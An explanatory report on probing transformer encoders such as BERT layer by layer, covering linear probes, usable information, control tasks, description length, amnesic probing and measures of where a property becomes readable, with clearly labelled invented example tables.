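# Layer-by-layer probing of transformer encoders: where information becomes readable, and why supervised and unsupervised probes disagree

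## Encoder layers, hidden states and probes

Probing tests what information can be read from a neural network's internal vectors. A researcher takes a trained language model, records the vectors it computes while processing text, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from those vectors alone, such as a word's part of speech or whether a film review is favourable. If the probe does well on texts it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain information about the property in a form that this kind of classifier can use. Because language models compute vectors in successive layers, the researcher can repeat the test at each layer and plot the score against depth. In models such as BERT, the score often rises through most of the layers, then begins to fall before the last one. Even on the same vectors, a probe trained with labelled examples often scores far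 higher than one trained without labels.

BERT is a transformer, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Google researchers released BERT a year later, and *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The smaller, BERT-base, has twelve layers and 110 million parameters.

### One sentence through BERT-base

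BERT's tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. It keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into several pieces. The sentence "The film was not bad." becomes six tokens, counting the full stop. BERT then adds a classification token at the start and a separator token at the end, which makes eight.

The embedding layer then looks up three learned vectors for each token and adds them together. One is for the token itself, one for its position, and one for the segment it belongs to (BERT can take two passages at once). The sum, a vector of 768 numbers, is the token's layer 0 representation. It does not yet depend on the other tokens in the sentence, so "bad" has the same vector here as it would in "The film was very bad."

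Tokens begin to exchange information in the twelve encoder layers, each of which updates every token's vector in two steps. In the first step, attention, learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. For each token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, scales the results, and converts them into weights that sum to one. The token then receives the weighted sum of all the values, so the vector for "bad" can include information from "not". BERT-base runs twelve of these operations in parallel in each layer, with separate matrices, and combines their outputs. The second step is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072, applying a non-linear function and compressing the result back to 768.

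Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was there before. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ stands for the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, one layer computes

$$u_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_i(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_n^{(\ell-1)})\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{LN}\big(u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(u_i)\big).$$

The vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) calls this arrangement Post-LN because the normalisation comes after each addition. BERT's running vector is therefore rescaled repeatedly, and layer 1's contribution goes through more than twenty further rescalings by the end of layer 12.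 Most later models normalise the input of each step instead, which leaves the running vector a true sum. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes this as the current standard. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) notes that GPT-2 already worked this way, while BERT and RoBERTa do not. A layer in GPT-2 is therefore not quite the same thing as a layer in BERT or RoBERTa.

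The model computes thirteen hidden states for each of the eight tokens, 104 vectors in total. Only the last layer's states go to the output head, which predicts missing words by converting a hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. During training, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The model has to recover the original tokens from the context on both sides. Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture to reduce the mismatch between training and ordinary use, where the mask token never appears. BERT was also trained on next-sentence prediction, which used the final state of the classification token to predict whether the second passage followed the first or came from elsewhere in the corpus. The loss has no term for sentiment or grammar at any layer,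 so if a probe can read them, they are a by-product of training on these two tasks.

Two variants of BERT appear often in probing work. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture but trained it for longer, in bigger batches and on about ten times as much text, with new masks drawn during training and no next-sentence prediction. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed the attention step to give each token one vector for its content and another for its relative position. It adds absolute position only after the last layer, just before the model predicts the masked words.

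All three are encoders, so every token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. In a decoder, the design behind the GPT models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, which lets the model generate text from left to right. In the example, BERT's state for "not" can depend on "bad" from layer 1 on, while a decoder's cannot at any layer.

### How to run a probe

To probe a model layer by layer, a researcher freezes it, runs labelled texts through it, and stores the hidden states of one layer. She fits a small classifier that maps the stored states to the labels, scores it on held-out examples, and then does the same for the next layer. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes $f_\ell(x)$ for the model's representation of input $x$ at layer $\ell$, and defines the probe as a function $g: f_\ell(x) \mapsto \hat z$ that predicts a property $z$. He points out that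 the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model and its training data, so a curve of scores across layers also depends on all four.

If the encoder were not frozen, training the probe could change it. The encoder might then rearrange its representations to suit the probing task, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) observe in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, and the score would describe a different model. Freezing also saves computation, because a single pass through BERT yields the states of all thirteen levels, and a probe can be trained on the stored states repeatedly without running the model again. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) measured about 100 examples a second when running an image network, compared with about 6,000 a second when reading from the hard drive.

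The usual probe is linear. For a yes-or-no property it computes

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ a vector of 768 weights and $b$ a single number. Geometrically, the probe projects the state on one direction, that of $w$, and checks which side of a threshold it falls on. Logistic regression fits $w$ and $b$ to labels; contrast-consistent search fits them without labels, by requiring that the probabilities for two opposite answers to a question be confident and sum to one. With labels and the standard cross-entropy loss the fit is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio stress, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum and a low score at some layer is not the fault of an unlucky start. A probe with layers of its own loses that guarantee, and it could also do part of the work that the researcher wants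 to credit to the model.

The method has changed little since. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in code, still describes a linear classifier after each layer of a language model, and gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example of something to predict. The terms are used less consistently, though. Carpentries Incubator's online lesson *Explainability methods* probes BERT-base on film reviews, and its code comments call the probe a simple linear classifier, but the code gives it a hidden layer and a non-linear function. The same code adds one to each index when it reports progress, so the embedding layer appears as "layer 1". Because of such differences in probes and numbering, two published curves can differ even when the models are the same. This report counts the embeddings as layer 0 and the top of BERT-base as layer 12.

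### Which vector the probe reads

A layer holds one hidden state per token, eight for the example sentence, but a probe needs a single input of fixed size. For a property of one word, the probe can use that word's state. If the tokeniser has split the word, the researcher must choose which piece's state to use; Devlin and colleagues used the first. For a property of a phrase, Tenney and colleagues gave the probe only the states inside the phrase, so anything it gets right about the phrase's role in the sentence must have reached those states through the encoder.

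To probe for a property of a whole sentence, researchers commonly use the hidden state of the classification token. RoBERTa has no token of that name, so they use its start-of-sequence token instead, as *DefSent* (2021) explains. Other common methods average the states of all tokens or take the maximum across tokens in each of the 768 dimensions. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) also describes averaging over the last few layers, which may make a better sentence vector but would blur the differences between layers. In a decoder, the natural choice is the last token, because only its state can depend on the entire text.

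Choosing between averaged token vectors and the classification token can change results a lot. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) used BERT's output, without further training, to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning, and compared its rankings with human ratings on seven datasets. The mean rank correlation (times 100) was 54.81 with averaged token vectors and 29.19 with the classification token. Averaging vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 61.32. These scores use cosine similarity, which depends on every direction in the space. A trained probe can pick out the one direction it needs, so the gap between the two BERT scores may well be smaller for a probe. The classification token's low score fits Devlin and colleagues' warning that its vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, because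 it was trained with next-sentence prediction. RoBERTa dropped that task, so its start token has no training task of its own.

The effect is starker at layer 0, where it follows from the architecture alone. The classification token has the same vector there in every input, since the token, its position and its segment never change, so a sentiment probe on it can do no better than guess. With the same model, reviews and kind of probe, the average of the token vectors starts well above chance, because it is a bag of words and a probe can use words like "dreadful" and "wonderful" without any context. A steep early climb in the classification token's curve would mostly reflect how quickly attention moves information about the other words to that token.

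### From image networks to layer curves

Researchers were training classifiers on word vectors and on the hidden states of translation systems before BERT. Belinkov traces the practice in language research to 2015. The linear probe as a standard instrument, and its name, come from Alain and Bengio, who worked on image recognition. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings without affecting it.

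Alain and Bengio's best-known result comes from ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. A linear probe on the input got 99% of held-out images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost without interruption to 31% after the sixteenth and last. Inception v3, another image network, showed the same pattern. Linear separability, meaning how well a flat boundary can sort the states into classes, therefore rose steadily with depth. The comparison is slightly confounded by probe size. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the image, but the number of channels grows with depth, so the probe after the last block had 2,048 inputs, compared with 256 after the first. This difference cannot fully explain the improvement, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks of equal width.

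We can expect such a curve in an image classifier because its last layer is a linear classifier and the probes predicted the same classes that the network had learned to distinguish. A sentiment probe on BERT differs because BERT learned to predict masked words. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions at every layer, so the number of probe inputs can't explain differences in accuracy between layers. The figures below are invented, but the shape of the curve is typical. They give the percentage accuracy of two linear probes on the same hidden states of a twelve-layer encoder, for a yes-or-no property where guessing gives 50%.

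| Layer (invented data) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with labels | 64 | 69 | 76 | 83 | 88 | 86 | 80 |
| Probe trained without labels | 51 | 52 | 57 | 66 | 63 | 55 | 53 |

The first row peaks at layer 8 and then falls by eight points, a drop we would not expect from the photographs. Real losses can be much smaller. Devlin and colleagues fed hidden states from a frozen BERT-base to a separate two-layer recurrent network that marks names in text. It scored 91.0 on the embeddings, 95.6 on the second-to-last layer and 94.9 on the last layer, so there was a slight drop even with a network far stronger than a linear probe. Since every layer adds to the vector it receives, it is not obvious why a property should become easier to read through most of the layers and then harder again.

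The probe in the second row differs from the first only in its training objective, which uses no labels. Both probes have the same form and read the same 768 numbers. The unlabelled probe's accuracy peaks at a different layer, and at layer 8 it is 63%, compared with 88% for the labelled probe. Either the property is harder to find at layer 8 than the first row suggests, or the unlabelled probe has found something else.

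## What it means for a layer to contain information

Suppose a linear probe reads sentiment from layer 8 of BERT with 88% accuracy. Saying that layer 8 contains the sentiment of the text can mean three things. The information may be present, meaning that the hidden states differ statistically between favourable and unfavourable texts, so an observer with unlimited data and computing power could do better than guess. It may be readable, meaning that a stated kind of probe, such as a linear one, can extract it. Or the model may use it, meaning that its own predictions would change if someone removed the information from the states. The 88% accuracy measures readability. It also shows that the information is present, since a probe cannot extract what is not there, but it does not show whether BERT uses it.

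### Why depth cannot add information

Presence is the easiest of these to settle, because a theorem does most of the work. The mutual information between a label $Y$ and some vectors $X$,

$$I(Y;X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\right],$$

is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. For a yes-or-no property whose two answers are equally common, it lies between 0 and 1. Let $H^{(\ell)}$ stand for all the hidden states of layer $\ell$ together. The next layer computes its states from $H^{(\ell)}$ and its own fixed weights, without access to the original text. The data processing inequality then gives

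$$I(Y; H^{(\ell+1)}) \le I(Y; H^{(\ell)}).$$

A layer can lose information about the input but cannot add any. If two reviews had identical states at layer 3, they would have identical states at every later layer, and no probe could tell them apart at those layers.

BERT probably loses nothing either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that BERT never gives exactly the same vector to tokens from two different sentences. This is a mild assumption, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors (they ignore the rounding of numbers in a real computer). The mapping from sentences to states is then reversible, and for a sentence $S$

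$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(Y;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(Y;S).$$

Both steps apply the data processing inequality, first to BERT and then to its inverse. The states therefore hold exactly as much information about any property of the sentence as the sentence itself does. If the assumption holds at every layer, the mutual information between sentiment and the full set of states is constant from layer 0 to layer 12. But the labelled probe's accuracy in the invented table rises and falls over the same layers. So saying that a property "emerges" at some layer of the full set can only mean that it becomes readable there.

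Most probes read less than the full set of token states, and the inequality does not hold for a single token. Attention computes $h_i^{(\ell+1)}$ from the states of all tokens, so one token's vector can gain information that was at other positions a layer earlier. The classification token is the extreme case, because its layer 0 vector is constant and therefore contains zero bits about sentiment. An average over tokens can also gain information. "The film was not bad but good" and "The film was not good but bad" consist of the same words, so their averages at layer 0 are practically identical, although the full sets of states differ. After attention mixes the tokens, the averages can differ too.

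This transfer doesn't require any training. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) studied ELMo, a language model from shortly before BERT with two recurrent layers on top of context-free word vectors. They compared it with a copy that had random weights everywhere above the word vectors. A probe that labels the grammatical relation between two words scored 80.9% on the word vectors, 90.3% on the first random layer and 94.0% on the first trained layer. Random mixing of context thus accounted for about 70% of the first trained layer's improvement over the word vectors. A steep rise just after layer 0 in a single-token curve may therefore have little to do with what the model has learned.

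### Information relative to a family of probes

If mutual information is flat across layers, a layer curve must be measuring something else. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a quantity that fits, usable information. Their starting example is an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as its plain text because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. An observer with limited computing power learns almost nothing from it.

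Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer may use, for instance all linear probes. The best loss that the family can achieve is

$$L_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big],$$

where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the correct label $y$ after seeing $x$. Usable information is the improvement over the best predictor in the family that sees no input at all:

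$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=L_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-L_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The family $\mathcal V$ must include predictors that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear probes, usable information is the number of bits that a linear probe can read.

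Computation can increase usable information. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate $a$, which is +1 if the adjective in a review is favourable and −1 if not, and another coordinate $b$, which is −1 if the word "not" precedes the adjective and +1 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common, and the sentiment of the review is the product $ab$. The two coordinates determine the sentiment, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The usable information for a linear probe is 0 bits, because any weight on $a$ or $b$ hurts as often as it helps, and the probe can do no better than assign 50% probability to each sentiment. If the next layer adds a third coordinate equal to $ab$, the linear probe can predict the sentiment perfectly and its usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same. A later layer could also discard the third coordinate and keep the first two,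 which would return the probe to chance without reducing the mutual information.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still relies on this definition and points out that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information but little usable information. Mutual information is also notoriously hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, whereas Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from a sample. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is looser for more flexible probe families. Layer curves usually show accuracy instead, which is cruder because it ignores how confident the probe was. With either measure, BERT itself may not use the information that the probe can use.

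### Does the probe read the property or learn it?

The definition lets the researcher choose the probe family, and much of the methodological debate about probing concerns that choice. With a flexible probe and enough labelled data, a high score may reflect what the probe learned from the labels more than what the model encodes. A hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to, so a part-of-speech probe could memorise that "film" is a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can memorise like this.

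A control task for part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags assigns one random tag to each word in the vocabulary and uses it for every occurrence of that word, whatever the context. "Film", for example, might always be tagged as an adverb. The random tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can only solve the task by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

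On the first recurrent layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, because it was far better at memorising the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help. At finding each word's grammatical head, however, the one-hidden-layer network scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words). Hewitt and Liang conclude that the bilinear probe can't extract some of the information about sentence structure.

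Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to guess the tag. A small fall in accuracy with depth could therefore mean that word identity is becoming harder to read, while the model represents grammar as well as before or better.

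The same explanation reveals a weakness in the control task: its score depends on how readable word identity is in the states, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works through prompts. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels rule out any help from the representation.

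The usefulness of a control task also depends on what gets a random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. But if every example gets its own random label, a probe can't learn anything that carries over to held-out text. It then scores near chance, and selectivity is little more than accuracy on the real task minus chance. Hewitt and Liang's version is informative because each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears.

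Voita and Titov measure the effort behind a score instead of subtracting a baseline. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, that only Alice has the labels, and that she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the states predict the labels well, a probe can compress them, but Bob also needs the probe. In the online version of the code, he gets it by training along with her. Alice sends a first small block of labels uncompressed, both train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and block boundaries $t_1 < \dots < t_S$, the total length is

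$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly and so produces a long code. A second version of the code, the variational code, counts the cost of sending the probe's weights directly.

A large probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, so its selectivity would be negative. The variational code was still much longer for the random tags, at 267 kilobits against 163. The training procedure for this code also removes units that the probe doesn't need, and memorising the random tags took more units. The probe's two 1,000-unit hidden layers shrank to 214 and 137 units for the random tags, and to 33 and 49 for the real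 ones.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was higher for the second (97.48% against 97.38%). The code was consistently shorter for the first layer, at about 85 kilobits compared with 103 for the second. The first layer is therefore better for part of speech by description length, but the second is better by selectivity. The rankings differ because description length measures the effort needed to predict the real tags by any route, including word identity, while selectivity penalises a layer for making word identity easy to read. A researcher therefore has to decide whether word identity is a legitimate clue before claiming that one layer represents a property better than another.

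Pimentel and colleagues reject the search for a suitably weak probe. A probe's cross-entropy can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the states are known. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest one. They see no difference between learning the task and finding the information in the states, so they argue that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. They also ask why a measure should penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising a great deal.

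They followed their own advice when testing a multilingual BERT on eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep networks and kept the best, then compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, a context-free method like GloVe. In English, a word's part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. FastText's vectors reduced this uncertainty to 0.39 bits, and BERT's reduced it to 0.23. BERT's vectors gave more information about part of speech than fastText's in only five of the eleven languages. They gave more information about grammatical relations in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the total entropy.

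In the other six languages, BERT appeared to hold no more information about part of speech than fastText, and usually less. The data processing inequality means it cannot actually hold less, because BERT's vector for a word also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the apparent shortfall to the difficulty of learning from a finite set of examples, so even their strongest probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract. They concede that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the representation, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction. Their argument is right for anyone who wants to know how much information is present, but it helps little with a layer curve, because we already know that the curve for the full set of states is flat. Differences between layers appear only with a limited probe, so a layer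 curve needs its probe family stated alongside it.

### The layer-0 test

Even with a well-chosen probe, a high score at layer 8 could reflect information already present in the input. The simplest check is to run the same probe on layer 0, before any attention. If the score is as high there as at any later layer, the embeddings alone were enough for this probe, and the curve across layers doesn't show where the model builds the feature.

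*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. Leung trained linear probes on averaged hidden states from Gemma 3 1B, a small decoder with 26 layers. The first task was to separate favourable from unfavourable adjectives in fixed sentence templates, and no adjective in the test set appeared in training. Accuracy was 100% at layer 0 and stayed close to that in later layers. The probe could classify unseen adjectives at layer 0 because words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" already have similar embeddings.

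For the second task, Leung added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as favourable and "not wonderful" as unfavourable. The label is then the product $ab$ from the example above, which a linear probe cannot compute from a sum of word vectors. Accuracy rose from 50% at layer 0 to 100% by layer 8. The exact layer is uncertain because the test used only 64 sentences built from templates, but the contrast between the two curves is clear. Although both probes reached 100%, only the second curve shows the model making something readable that was not readable before. As Leung notes, the curve doesn't identify the components that combined the words or prove that they did so at layer 8.

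The layer-0 test doesn't work on the classification token, which starts at chance for any property. To measure how much information the words alone carry, a researcher has to probe the averaged token vectors or the state of the word in question. Accuracy at layer 0 is then often between chance and the ceiling. In the invented table, the labelled probe's accuracy is 64% at layer 0 and 88% at layer 8, so at most 24 points are an improvement on the embeddings.

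### From readable to used

To test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, a researcher has to change those states and see what happens to the model's output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT-base by removing a property, such as part of speech, from the states and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then projected the states so that they no longer varied along the directions the classifier had used. They repeated both steps on the projected states, with a new classifier each time, until a classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Removing directions damages a state whatever they encode, so as a control they also measured the effect of removing the same number of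 random directions.

The table gives their results for the last layer with the target word visible in the input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages. With no directions removed, BERT predicted the word correctly 94% of the time.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
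|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is readable but apparently unused at this point. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage caused by removing the property (absolute rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). They conclude that a high probing score doesn't show that the model uses the property.

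The conclusion is sound, but the correlation is weak support for it. Raw accuracy overstates how well the probe does on named entities, because always guessing the most common label already gives 86%. If we subtract each property's baseline from its probe's score, the rank correlation with damage in the same table rises to 0.77. Ranking the properties by damage also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, from 738 for grammatical relations down to 22 for the ends of phrases. Elazar and colleagues warn that this number varies too much to rank the properties by importance. With only six properties, neither correlation is strong evidence.

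They also removed properties from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. With the target word visible, a probe could read coarse part of speech at every layer with more than 80% accuracy, but removing part of speech hurt the model by far the most at layer 11, reducing its performance by about 41 points. With the word masked, as in most of BERT's training, removing part of speech hurt most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although a probe could read it accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a property was easiest to read was therefore not a reliable guide to where removing it would hurt performance.

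Erasing information from one layer didn't always keep it unreadable in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers with the word visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. By the data processing inequality, later layers can't recover lost information, so it must have survived in a form that linear classifiers couldn't read, or in the special tokens, which the method doesn't change.

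The largest problem is that INLP removes much more than the target property. Erasing 738 of 768 directions leaves little of the state intact. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the last-layer experiment for grammatical relations and the two kinds of part of speech. For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP did, so those results are not evidence that the model uses those properties.

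They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average state for that label and the average for all others. LEACE also removes a small number of directions, with a proof that no linear information about the property remains. The damage shrank considerably:

| Property | Original INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
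| Grammatical relation | 87 | 15 | 7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 82 | 29 | 23 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 32 | 7 | 4 |

These are losses in percentage points from a starting accuracy of 94%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that BERT does use all three properties to predict words. But a few dozen random directions are a lenient control, because a random direction is unlikely to matter much for anything. Although a probe can read coarse part of speech with 92% accuracy, removing it now lowers word-prediction accuracy by only a few points, mostly because of function words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points with either method, while accuracy on verbs didn't change. Elazar and colleagues' layer-by-layer results rely on INLP, so they may also overstate how much the model depends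 on each property.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on the results of patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Each probe learns to predict from the state whether the patch will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the experimenters shuffled the success labels among states from the same position and trained new probes on them. The real probes beat the control probes in area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes come closer than a part-of-speech probe to measuring whether the model uses the information, because they predict the result of a causal test.

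## How to say at which layer information emerges

Leung's probe for negated adjectives scored 50% at layer 0 and 100% by layer 8. We could say that the property emerges at the first layer where the score passes 75%, at the average of all the layers that improved the score, or at layer 8, where the score peaks. These answers are close together when the score rises steeply. Many scores rise more slowly, and then a claim such as "BERT works out grammar before meaning" can be true on one measure and false on another.

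### One encoder, several answers

The invented figures below describe an encoder with three layers above the embeddings. The first row gives results for separate probes, each trained on one layer. In the second row, each probe could also use all the layers below its own. The third row gives the weights that a single probe learned for combining the embeddings and all three layers.

| Invented data | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
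|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, this layer alone (%) | 60 | 79 | 88 | 84 |
| Accuracy, all layers up to this one (%) | 60 | 80 | 90 | 91 |
| Learned weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The peak layer, layer 2 in the first row, is the easiest measure to read off. But if a curve is nearly flat around its peak, a tiny change in the scores can move the peak by several layers. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn give the example of a probe for verb tense on BERT-base, whose scores at layer 6, in the middle of the model, and layer 11, near the top, differ by at most 0.3 percentage points.

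A threshold is less sensitive to a flat top, but someone has to choose it. In the first row, the property emerges at layer 1 with a threshold of 75% and at layer 2 with a threshold of 85%. No single threshold suits every task, either. In experiments on Dutch text, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found that accuracy never fell below 97.9% on named entities and never rose above 72.9% on coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing). With a threshold of 80%, named entities would emerge at layer 0 and coreference would never emerge.

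Mixing weights use all the layers at once. The probe reads a weighted sum of a token's hidden states,

$$m_i=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell)},\qquad s=\mathrm{softmax}(a),$$

and learns the numbers $a$ and the scale $\gamma$ during its own training. The softmax makes the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ positive and makes them sum to one. Their centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$, is the average depth from which the probe draws. In the example it is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.7, a little above the 1.5 that equal weights would give.

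The expected layer uses the second row. If $S(\ell)$ is the score of a probe that can combine layers 0 to $\ell$, the gain from layer $\ell$ is $\Delta^{(\ell)}=S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)$, and

$$E_\Delta[\ell]=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

The gains in the example are 20, 10 and 1 points, so the expected layer is (20 + 20 + 3)/31, or about 1.4, although the best cumulative score is at layer 3. Rearranging the sum makes the measure easier to picture:

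$$E_\Delta[\ell]=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\frac{S(L)-S(\ell)}{S(L)-S(0)}.$$

Each term is the share of the total gain still missing after layer $\ell$. Here the shares are 31/31, 11/31 and 1/31. A property has a low expected layer if most of its improvement comes early, whatever the last few layers add.

The expected layer doesn't depend on the size of the improvement. Cumulative scores of 90, 92, 93 and 93.1 also give 1.4, even though the embeddings alone account for 90 of the 93.1 points. This matters for tasks like Dutch named entities, where the best and worst scores differed by 1.2 points.

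Drops in the cumulative score cause a worse problem. Suppose the score of a twelve-layer encoder rises by 3 points at layer 1, stays level, and drops by 2 points at layer 12. The formula then gives an expected layer of (3 − 24)/1 = −21. In principle the score should never drop, because the probe could ignore the new layer, but de Vries and colleagues saw drops in the later layers of both their models. Tenney and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting, since an extra layer can add distracting features. Real results are unlikely to be this absurd, but any late drop lowers the expected layer, so a probe that overfits can make a property seem to emerge earlier than it does.

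### The classical pipeline

Tenney and colleagues used the centre of gravity and the expected layer to test whether BERT processes language in the same order as a traditional language-processing system, which runs separate programs in sequence. One labels parts of speech, the next uses those labels to parse the sentence, and later ones identify who did what to whom.

Edge probing makes such different tasks comparable by putting them all into the same format. The probe receives the hidden states of one or two spans of text and predicts a label for the span or the pair. The classifier has the same design for all eight tasks, so its architecture can't explain differences in results between them.

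| Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | Whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on |
| Constituents | The type of a phrase, such as a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | The grammatical relation between two words, such as subject and verb |
| Named entities | Whether a name belongs to a person, a place, an organisation and so on |
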